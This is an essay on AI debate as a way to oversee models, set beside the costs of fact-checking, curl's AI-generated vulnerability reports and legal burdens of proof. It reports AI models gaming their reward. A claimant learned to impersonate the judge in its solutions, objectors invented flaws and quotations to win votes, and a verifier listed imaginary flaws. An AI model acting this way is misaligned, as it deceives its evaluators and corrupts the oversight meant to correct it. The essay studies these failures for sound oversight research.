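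Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from a false view of the topic but change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterward, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. Claude appears to have refused to believe the honest side, but it may also have been following its instructions, since it had to guess how stubborn the experimenters wanted it to be.

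### Judges who give up the right answer

In a further experiment, panels of three or seven AI judges discussed the debate before ruling. Some judges on each panel started with the correct answer and the others with a wrong one, and one side always had a majority of one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

| Panel | Minority judges who abandoned the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
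|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the first two rows could challenge the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but these rows are weak evidence against it. The judges had already heard the debate and were talking among themselves, and their strongest tendency was to follow the majority. In panels of three copies that didn't have to reach agreement, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. The judges with false views may also have followed their instructions more rigidly.

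Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same judge fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically clear with seven judges but not with three. The mixed panels also gave the judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any arrangement, so adding copies of the same judge looks like a poor way to get a correct objection accepted.

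## False objections and how debate training limits them

Objections can be fabricated too. A judge who accepts objections more readily will accept more false ones, and this matters more as claimants become more accurate. Suppose an objector attacks every answer, and the judge accepts 80% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones. Then 43% of the accepted objections are false if the claimant is right 75% of the time, rising to 83% if the claimant is right 95% of the time.

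According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that critiques written by AI models help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the models sometimes describe problems that don't exist. If a model loses nothing by inventing a problem, someone else has to refute it.

A debate printed by Kenton and colleagues shows how much work it can take to reject a false objection. The question asks for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The claimant correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The objector replied in about 80 words that the claimant had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge, which voted eight times, redid the algebra and rejected the objection. Its explanation for just one of those votes runs to more than a thousand words.

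### What debate training achieved

The debaters in this experiment were copies of one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues kept fixed throughout training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and the judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The two debaters split the reward in proportion to the judge's votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

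On problems held back from training, the claimant's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge scored its solutions without hearing an objector and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

A gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from only four training runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without an objector, the claimant's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. One wrong solution includes an imaginary opponent who "can't find flaws". With a real objector, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This helps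 a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

### What the objectors learned

The standard prompt told the objector to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. The objector often did so early in training but rarely did later. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour. This happened because the reward favoured false objections. An objector that concedes a correct answer scores close to zero. One that invents a flaw scores no lower if it wins no votes, and scores 0.125 if it wins one vote out of eight.

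Many of the trained objectors' points were true, for example that the claimant had skipped a step. But even a true point could mislead the judge, who had to rule on the final answer and not the reasoning. Objectors also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

Bluffing worked better against a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the objector routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the claimant had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

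In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that debate can work as intended even if the objector lies. The developer keeps only the claimant's opening answer, so the objector can argue as hard as possible whatever the facts, like a defence lawyer. This is true only if correct answers still win more often than wrong ones, though they don't have to win every time. If correct answers win 90% of debates and wrong ones 30%, being right raises a claimant's chance of winning by 60 percentage points. If bluffing by the objector reduces those rates to 50% and 20%, being right still raises it by 30 points. But if bluffs work so well that both kinds of answer almost always lose, the claimant has little reason to be right.

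A developer could try to avoid teaching objectors to bluff by not training them, but the evidence conflicts on whether untrained objectors are effective. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems and Lean proofs, adding an objector reduced the claimant's tendency to win with wrong answers. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy, so an untrained objector seemed to be enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with an untrained objector did no better than no objector. Kenton and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to real training, since Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions and selecting from existing samples can't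 produce tactics that a model would learn gradually.

### Limiting the length of objections

Kenton and colleagues first ran debates without a word limit. The objector's critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. According to their post, the claimant's accuracy collapsed. The judge's preference has some basis, because long critiques tend to find more problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted bugs in code and then rated critiques of it. Critiques that covered many points usually scored higher for catching the planted bug and for not omitting serious problems. This is one reason to rate invented bugs and nitpicks separately.

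Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words stopped the objector from taking over, and the claimant reached similar accuracy under all three. The limits applied only to what the judge saw, so the objector could still reason privately at length. At 150 words, the objector became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate. The study reports no limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how much longer critiques could get before training fails.

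Another group trained debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time, and its objectors learned to make harsh, baseless critiques that the judge accepted. In debates where the objector spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the claimant could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, although the claimant's accuracy still rose.

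Kenton and colleagues see the difficulty of the problems as a key difference. The other group's model could already solve and judge most of its problems, and they think this led that group to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because their objectors also exploited the judge when they had no word limit, even though those problems were hard enough. The word limits probably matter more.

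A word limit puts honest objectors at a disadvantage when a flaw is complicated. An objector can claim in one sentence that a proof contains a catastrophic error, but explaining a subtle error may take several paragraphs. Short objections are often enough in competition mathematics. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the objector showed that the claimant's minimum value depended on a case that could never occur, and the judge ruled against the claimant. An objection to a contract might have to explain how three clauses conflict, which is harder to do in so little space. The limit also matters because honest objectors are not very persuasive to begin with. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded an objector for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it learned to do so only slowly.

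### Checking the objection

The simplest check is to let the claimant reply. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and raised the claimant's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In one of these debates, the objector asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The claimant answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and won. But claimants also used rebuttals to make accusations in capital letters. With the normal judge, the extra turn gave no advantage. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

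A rebuttal makes the claimant refute a false objection, but a developer can give that work to a separate model instead. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 1 (correct), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, the researchers rewarded the verifier only for giving scores close to those of human experts. It therefore earned full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof a 0, even if every flaw it listed was imaginary.

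To prevent this, they trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. This checker gives a report 0 if all the listed flaws are false and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's reward became the product of its reward for accurate scoring and the checker's rating:

| Proof | Verifier's report | Reward before | Reward with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Score 0, real flaw | 1 | 1 |
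| Fatally flawed | Score 0, one real flaw and one invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed | Score 0, invented flaw only | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Score 1, no flaws | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Score 0, invented flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Score 1, no flaws | 1 | 1 |

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The checker produced these quality ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the checker rates highly.

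The table also shows that debate would lose the penalty for missing flaws if it copied only the checker. The checker is instructed to accept a report of no flaws even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the reward for accurate scoring penalizes a verifier for missing a flaw, and that reward requires someone to know the right score. Without that reward, the verifier's safest policy would be to report nothing. A debate needs the judge's verdict to give the objector a reason to report flaws.

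Shao and colleagues observe that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They later used this to label new proofs without human experts. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the system accepted a reported flaw only if most of several checks confirmed it. If the checks confirmed no flaw, the system labelled the proof correct. This default favours the claimant, so an obfuscated argument could pass. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but the proofs were answers to competition problems, and nobody had built them to hide an error.

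The claimant also did some of the checking. The model that wrote proofs had to assess its own proof, and this assessment counted for 24% of its reward. A fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 if the model accurately described the flaw and nothing if it called the proof correct. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them.

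If the checker wrongly rejects a true objection, an honest objector loses its reward for work it did properly. Repeating the check helps only if the errors are independent. If each check is right about a true objection 80% of the time, the majority of five independent checks will be right 94% of the time, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a different test, based on what a critique achieves. The method trains a strong model on critiques from a weaker one, keeping a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the strong model's revised answer is correct. This filters out many false objections, but the developer has to know the correct answer, and the method also discards true objections that the strong model couldn't use to fix its answer.

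### Penalising false objections

A penalty would make bluffing worse than conceding. OpenAI describes a similar trade-off for a model that reviews code. A comment is worth making if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by what it would save, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 1 unit and checking it takes 0.1. If a false alarm does 1 unit of damage, the reviewer should comment only when it is more than 55% sure. If a false alarm does 4 units of damage, that threshold rises to 82%.

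This rule disadvantages honest objectors who are unsure. An objector that knows one of ten steps is false, but not which one, has a 10% chance of naming the right step and would stay silent at either threshold. Heavy penalties therefore help claimants who hide their errors well. Allowing draws is a softer approach that makes conceding more attractive, but in preliminary runs Kenton and colleagues found it did no better than training without an objector.

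False objections can hurt an honest objector even when the rules don't penalize them. The objectors in Arcadia Alignment's experiments couldn't reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. This made the judge suspicious of the real one too. Private reasoning lets an objector discard bad ideas before the judge sees them.

Somebody also has to establish that an objection is false before penalizing it. A word limit doesn't require anyone to know who is right, which makes it the easiest remedy to apply to research or contracts. But a false objection can fit within the limit, so the judge still has to check what the objector says.

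## What refuting falsehoods costs people

A judge who checks objections spends time on false ones as well as true ones. People who refute falsehoods for a living have the same problem, and they often sum it up with Brandolini's law, the adage Sinha and colleagues cited. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a talk show.

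Brandolini's "order of magnitude" means a factor of about ten, but he hadn't measured anything. He was describing the common experience that suggesting something might be true is easier than showing that it isn't. With cold fusion, for example, a single anomalous experiment drew a lot of attention, and other people had to do much more work to find out what had gone wrong. To test the adage, somebody would have to record the effort spent on creating a falsehood and on refuting it. Research on fact-checking tends to measure other things, such as how long a correction took to appear and how many people saw it.

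### Professional fact-checking

Fact-checkers say their work is slow, but they rarely put a number on it. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of how stories spread between unreliable news websites, says that checking a story takes hours, citing earlier work. *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, gives a fuller account of where the time goes. Full Fact interviewed 19 fact-checking teams around the world, including its own, for about 90 minutes each. Facebook paid for the research.

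Africa Check's team in Senegal said that identifying the source of a claim was half the work. At every team, at least one editor reviewed each draft, and some drafts went through up to six layers of editing. Evidence could also be slow to arrive. Rappler, in the Philippines, waited months for a list of the projects in a government building programme. Some of this care is meant to prevent false refutations. Aos Fatos, in Brazil, once checked a claim that the president's pick for culture secretary was drawing a pension as an officer's daughter. It couldn't find her in the official database, but the database was incomplete, and Aos Fatos had to remove its article and apologise.

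Somebody who makes up a claim can skip all of these steps. But Full Fact didn't ask how long the false claims took to produce, and neither did most people who write about how little effort such claims take. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), for instance, argues that fake news takes few resources to produce and that generative AI has reduced them further, but it measures neither the resources nor the reduction.

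Delays are easier to measure. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on X around the 2022 US midterm elections. Two of the researchers searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour, as a curious reader might. They found 164 fact-checks covering 63 of the rumours (47%). The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about a rumour were already online by then.

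Whether a rumour was fact-checked depended more on the kind of claim than on how fast it spread. All nine rumours about statistically improbable results got a fact-check, compared with 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. This may be because vote counts are public, while checking a story about one polling station requires finding witnesses. The true share of rumours that were fact-checked may be a little higher than 47%, because the researchers left out fact-checks from outlets with a political bias and any that Google ranked too low.

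These figures show that most of the audience had moved on before the refutation arrived, and that few people saw it when it did. Fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about the rumours, and people nearly always shared them with others on their own political side. Wack and colleagues also cite a study of the 2016 US election in which fewer than 3% of the people who saw an article containing misinformation went on to read the fact-check of it. Their own figures don't measure the work involved, because they recorded neither the fact-checkers' hours nor the effort behind the rumours, and a fact-check that appears after four days may have taken one afternoon to write.

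Full Fact's own review of the research found that corrections rarely backfire by making the people who do see them more convinced of the falsehood. A correction may still leave some of the false belief in place, and it works best before the belief is entrenched, which is another reason a four-day delay matters.

The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

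### Vulnerability reports at curl

The software project curl, which makes a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, has published better figures on the work of refuting falsehoods. Its software has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project started a bug bounty in 2019 to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

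Someone who reports a vulnerability acts as an objector, claiming that the code contains a flaw. The maintainers have to defend the code and also judge whether the objection is right. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for about 30 minutes each, and sometimes for as long as three hours each, or between 1.5 and 12 person-hours in total. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all of that time.

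Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, so the team went through about 20 reports for each real one. That would take 30 person-hours by Stenberg's lowest estimate. About 20% of the reports were what he called AI slop. A typical example named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Most of the other invalid reports weren't recognisably the work of AI, though Stenberg suspected that AI had a hand in some of them.

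Stenberg doesn't say how long a slop report took to produce, so these figures cover only the refutation side of Brandolini's comparison. They are also one maintainer's estimates, not logged hours. In another post, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the team quickly dismissed most reports, although assessing one could take from hours to several days.

Meanwhile, the number of reports to curl kept growing, from 86 in 2024 to 140 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 28, 2025.

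### Attempts to make reporters pay

In May 2025, curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who submitted slop. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reposted, Stenberg said that he would charge these reporters for the wasted time if he could. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, the question about AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it, and banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

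Another suggestion was to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. Stenberg agreed that this would probably cut the number of reports a lot, but he thought it was a hostile way to run an open project. Also, neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, had a way to collect the money.

By the end of 2025, people were also using AI tools to find real flaws. In one December week, curl received six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. Stenberg also wrote in his weekly email of December 13, 2025, that people had used AI tools to find all three of the confirmed vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have kept out those three findings along with the slop.

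On February 1, 2026, curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne. It returned to the platform in March, but without paying for reports.

### Better reports, and more of them

Reports from March onward were much better. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to 15–16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Many of the rest described ordinary bugs. By October, slop had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026).

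When a reader asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which removed one reason to send bad ones. Better tools are probably still the larger part of the explanation, because the number of reports went up, and it should have fallen if money had been the main motive.

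| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | 20 |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% | 9 |

The improvement didn't reduce the maintainers' work. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg (2026) said in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on them. If each report took as long as he had estimated in 2025, seven a week would require between 10 and 84 person-hours. The real figure was probably towards the upper end, because good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function as soon as they look for the function, but a detailed report about real code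 needs a proper investigation, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

The project then acted to limit its workload. Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July 2026. In October, after receiving about ten new reports a day for a time, the team decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this spreads the work over more people but doesn't reduce the work per report. The change also shifts some of the risk to curl's users, since attackers can now read about a flaw before it is fixed.

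The curl team couldn't simply reject minor reports. Published vulnerabilities receive an entry in an international catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to create one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will create it. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also commits the team to explaining each rejection. The policy now asks reporters to do a small part of the work by describing the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations.

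The catalogue itself is less strict. In August 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company JFrog had examined 55 vulnerabilities from a single online repository and found that 54 were AI inventions. These had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database, and one had the highest possible severity score. Fabricated reports had therefore not gone away, although they had become rare at a project whose experienced maintainers read every submission.

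### When the flaw is real but doesn't matter

In November 2026, curl received the results of a scan that it had asked for from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important free software for security problems. The email listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
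- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Although 89% of these 45 reports were invalid by one measure, 41 described something that needed fixing, so only 9% were invalid by another. The AI was good at finding faults but bad at deciding which were security problems. Many recent reports to curl involve combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and a maintainer can recognize this only by knowing how people use the software. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of these findings might have qualified a year earlier.

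Stenberg's talk quotes one comparison, from the security company Contrast Security, of the cost of producing findings with the cost of checking them. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent 30 minutes on each, the review would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much.

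This is far above Brandolini's factor of ten, but it measures something else. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the total covers both true and false findings. Most of the gap comes from comparing the price of running a model with an engineer's wages. The gap would be much smaller if another model did the first review, since the critics that Deng and colleagues tested cost far less than an engineer.

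### Evidence against the adage

Some falsehoods take much less effort to refute than to produce. An amateur may work for years on a proof of a famous conjecture that a mathematician can reject in minutes. Brian Wansink, a food researcher, built up a large body of work over decades, and some of his critics considered many of its statistical errors elementary and easy to spot. But they spent a lot of energy persuading people with authority to act. In debate terms, finding the flaw took much less effort than showing it to the judge.

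Whichever side can settle a claim with one example has the easier job, and which side that is depends on the claim's logical form. An objector can refute a general claim with a single counterexample, as with the contest programs. A vulnerability report instead claims that at least one input lets an attacker do harm. The reporter can prove this with one working example, but the maintainers can refute it only by showing that no such input exists.

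A rule could require the side claiming a flaw to produce an example of it. For people who report vulnerabilities, writing code that reliably triggers a flaw used to be hard, but according to Stenberg it now takes "a prompt or two". A computer could run the example before any person read the report. That would have screened out the reports of invented crashes in 2025 but not the 36 reports of ordinary bugs, because a working example can show that a program misbehaves without showing that the misbehaviour matters.

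The adage also draws on a biased sample. Most nonsense convinces nobody and is forgotten without being refuted, so the falsehoods people remember fighting are the stubborn ones. The election rumours fit this explanation. Those that fact-checkers addressed had a median of 9,613 posts, compared with 1,687 for those they ignored, and the list already excluded rumours that hardly spread. We can therefore learn little about the average falsehood from the cost of an average fact-check.

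AI has also made some falsehoods easier to refute. *Specious Sites* describes a system that compares new articles with existing fact-checks and uses a trained classifier to decide whether a fact-check refutes an article, supports it or doesn't settle the matter. Someone still has to write the first fact-check of a claim, but people don't have to refute it again each time it comes back. Many of the fact-checkers Full Fact interviewed in 2020 doubted that a machine could weigh the credibility of evidence or recognise satire. The models available then were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer much from those doubts about what is possible now.

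curl now runs AI tools on its own code and uses AI reviewers to examine proposed changes. In a comment on Stenberg's post, a developer of HAProxy, another widely used free program, said that his project was using such tools to fix minor bugs before outsiders reported them. He expected this to save time later, partly because there would be fewer arguments about whether a bug was a vulnerability. If he is right, some of the effort of refuting reports will be replaced by earlier work by the people who write the code.

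### Which costs would remain between two AI debaters

The problems that Wack and colleagues measured mostly disappear in a debate. The judge sees the claim and the objection together, so it doesn't matter how far the claim has spread or whether its believers read fact-checks. Fatigue and lack of funding don't apply either, because the objector is a model that the developer runs.

The difficulty of getting evidence carries over to AI oversight in some cases. Fact-checkers spend much of their time tracing sources and waiting for documents, which two copies of one model can skip if they have read the same documents. But if the claimant is an agent that has spent a week running experiments, an objector that sees only the final report has no record of the discarded runs and is in much the same position as Rappler waiting for the government's list. Giving the objector the complete logs would take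 the claimant almost no effort and would save the objector from repeating the experiments.

The argument about forgotten falsehoods is weaker in a debate than in public life. Nobody has to refute a rumour that never catches on, but training rewards a claimant for answers that convince the judge. Training therefore removes the falsehoods that are easy to refute and leaves the kind that gave rise to the adage, which are hard to refute.

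curl's experience applies most directly to the judge. An AI system can produce a detailed objection for a few cents, and a person may need hours to decide whether it is right. Making the objections more accurate didn't solve this at curl, because there were more of them and each took longer to assess. A developer has more control than Stenberg does, since it can decide how many debates to run and how long each objection may be. It can also have models check the objections first, which leaves fewer for people to read. But curl's hardest cases concerned flaws that were real and perhaps unimportant, and a judge can't settle those without knowing what the work is for.

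A developer can't use Brandolini's factor of ten to predict how much more computing power an objector needs than a claimant. In the cases above, the two sides had very different resources: anonymous posters faced professional newsrooms, and AI tools faced volunteers with three hours a week. For two copies of the same model, a developer would have to measure the ratio by recording how much computing power the claimant uses to produce a false answer that persuades the judge, and how much the objector then needs to show what is wrong with it.

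## How courts assign proof and legal costs

A lawsuit costs the defendant money whether or not the complaint has merit. Shavell (1982) observed in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* that plaintiffs (the people suing) count only their own legal expenses when deciding whether to sue, although society bears both sides' costs. curl's maintainers had the same trouble with people who sent them bad reports, but they had no way to charge for the wasted time. Courts have ways to do this, and they also have rules about which side must produce evidence.

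### The burdens of production and persuasion

*Economics of Evidence and Proof* separates two legal meanings of "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to present evidence about a disputed fact. The burden of persuasion is the degree of certainty that the judge or jury needs before accepting the fact. A party that has the burden of production and presents no evidence loses on that point, so this burden serves as a default rule.

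In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that the strictness of the standard determines how a court's mistakes divide between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly clearing them.

The standard of proof doesn't settle who has to produce evidence. Even a plaintiff who needs a probability above 50% can win when neither side produces anything. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show this with the example of a videotape. Suppose both sides know what is on the tape, nobody disputes that it is genuine, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if neither side plays it. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it. If he doesn't, the court can conclude that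 he was at fault, even if it has to be 99% sure.

The court can draw this conclusion only because the defendant could have produced the evidence. Similarly, an objector's silence is good evidence for the claimant only if the objector could feasibly have found a flaw. That condition holds in doubly-efficient debate but not in the RSA-2048 debate, where the objector cannot feasibly find the flaw.

### Giving the burden to the side with cheaper evidence

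Hay and Spier ask which side should have the burden of production if the court wants to minimize what the parties spend on evidence. In their model, the parties dispute whether some event X happened, such as a surgeon being careless. Both sides know what the evidence shows, and presenting it is worth the cost to a side that needs it to win.

The side with the burden then presents the evidence only if it helps. The other side never presents any, because it either wins without doing so or would only be proving its opponent right. A burden on the plaintiff therefore costs money only when X happened, and a burden on the defendant costs money only when X didn't happen. The court should put the burden on the plaintiff if

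P(X) × plaintiff's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not X

where the probabilities take into account whatever the court knows at the start.

This helps explain why plaintiffs usually have the burden of proof. Suppose that people obey the law 90% of the time and that evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than it costs the defendant. The two sides of the formula are then 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so putting the burden on the plaintiff costs one-sixth as much as putting it on the defendant. The court should move the burden only if the facts it already has are at least six times as likely when the defendant broke the law as when he didn't. A failed operation isn't strong enough evidence, because operations often fail even when the surgeon is careful. A surgical instrument left inside the patient may well be strong enough, and courts then often require the surgeon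 to show that he took care.

Other exceptions depend on who has the evidence. A person who claims to have repaid a debt has to prove it, since a receipt is easy to produce. Suppose the receipt costs the borrower 1 to produce, while the lender would have to spend 20 checking its accounts to show that no payment arrived. Even if 90% of borrowers who say they have paid are telling the truth, putting the burden on the lender costs an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 per dispute, while putting it on the borrower costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, taxpayers usually have to prove their side of an income tax dispute because they know their own finances best.

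A plaintiff can often demand the defendant's documents, but this doesn't make the two sides' costs equal. The defendant may know which files matter, while the plaintiff has to search all of them and won't believe the defendant if it says a file contains nothing useful. Similarly, an objector that receives a week of an AI agent's logs still has to find the relevant entries.

The court could instead gather the evidence itself. It would have to investigate every case, whereas a plaintiff with the burden of proof presents evidence only when there is something to show. If the alleged event happened in one case out of ten, the court's search saves money only if it costs less than a tenth as much per case as the plaintiff's. This is another reason to keep the judge's share of the work in a debate small.

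The formula also applies to debaters if X is the event that the claimant's answer is wrong. If the claimant is right 75% of the time, the objector should have the burden unless showing a flaw takes more than 3 times as much work as showing that the answer is right. At 95%, the threshold rises to 19 times. More accurate claimants therefore strengthen the economic case for making the objector go first, even when refuting a claim takes more work than supporting it.

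But the model assumes that the side with the burden of proof can meet it. An objector facing an obfuscated argument can't, and would lose even though the answer was false. The formula also includes only what the parties spend on evidence. It leaves out the harm done by a wrong verdict because the court in the model never reaches one.

Under Hay and Spier's assumptions and an efficient standard of care, the burden also does not affect how people behave in the first place, because careless defendants lose and careful ones win whoever has to produce the evidence. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) treats incentives as the main purpose of a lawsuit. It finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. In a debate, the conduct at issue is the claimant's, so this argument also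 favours putting the burden on the objector.

### Who pays for the lawyers

Under the American rule, which US courts had settled on by 1796, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems* (Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar, 1984) quotes arguments for the rule that the Supreme Court listed in 1967. The Court reasoned that because lawsuits have uncertain outcomes, nobody should be penalized merely for bringing or defending one. It also said that poor people "might be unjustly discouraged" from suing if losing meant paying the other side's lawyers, and that courts would have to spend time working out reasonable fees. Braeutigam and colleagues suggest another reason for the rule. Early Americans distrusted lawyers and may have expected it to reduce lawyers' income.

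The English rule makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, up to a reasonable limit. One-way fee-shifting lets only one side, either the plaintiff or the defendant, recover its fees if it wins. If the rule favours plaintiffs, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's fees, but a winning defendant still pays its own.

*Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) compares all four rules. A plaintiff who cares only about the average outcome sues if the expected award is at least as large as the expected legal costs. The table applies this test to two claims when a trial would cost each side 15. The first claim is for 100 and has a 20% chance of success, so its expected award is 20. The second is for 12 and has an 80% chance, so its expected award is 9.6.

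| Rule | What the plaintiff expects to pay | Claim for 100, worth 20 on average | Claim for 12, worth 9.6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Own costs | 15, so sues | 15, so doesn't sue |
| English | Both sides' costs × chance of losing | 24, so doesn't sue | 6, so sues |
| One-way, favouring plaintiffs | Own costs × chance of losing | 12, so sues | 3, so sues |
| One-way, favouring defendants | Own costs + defendant's costs × chance of losing | 27, so doesn't sue | 18, so doesn't sue |

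The English rule discourages weak claims and makes small, strong ones worth bringing. A plaintiff is better off under it if their chance of winning exceeds the defendant's share of the total costs, which is 50% when both sides spend the same. The invented flaws in Kenton and colleagues' debates were weak claims of this kind, which the judge usually rejected, but the objector lost nothing by raising them.

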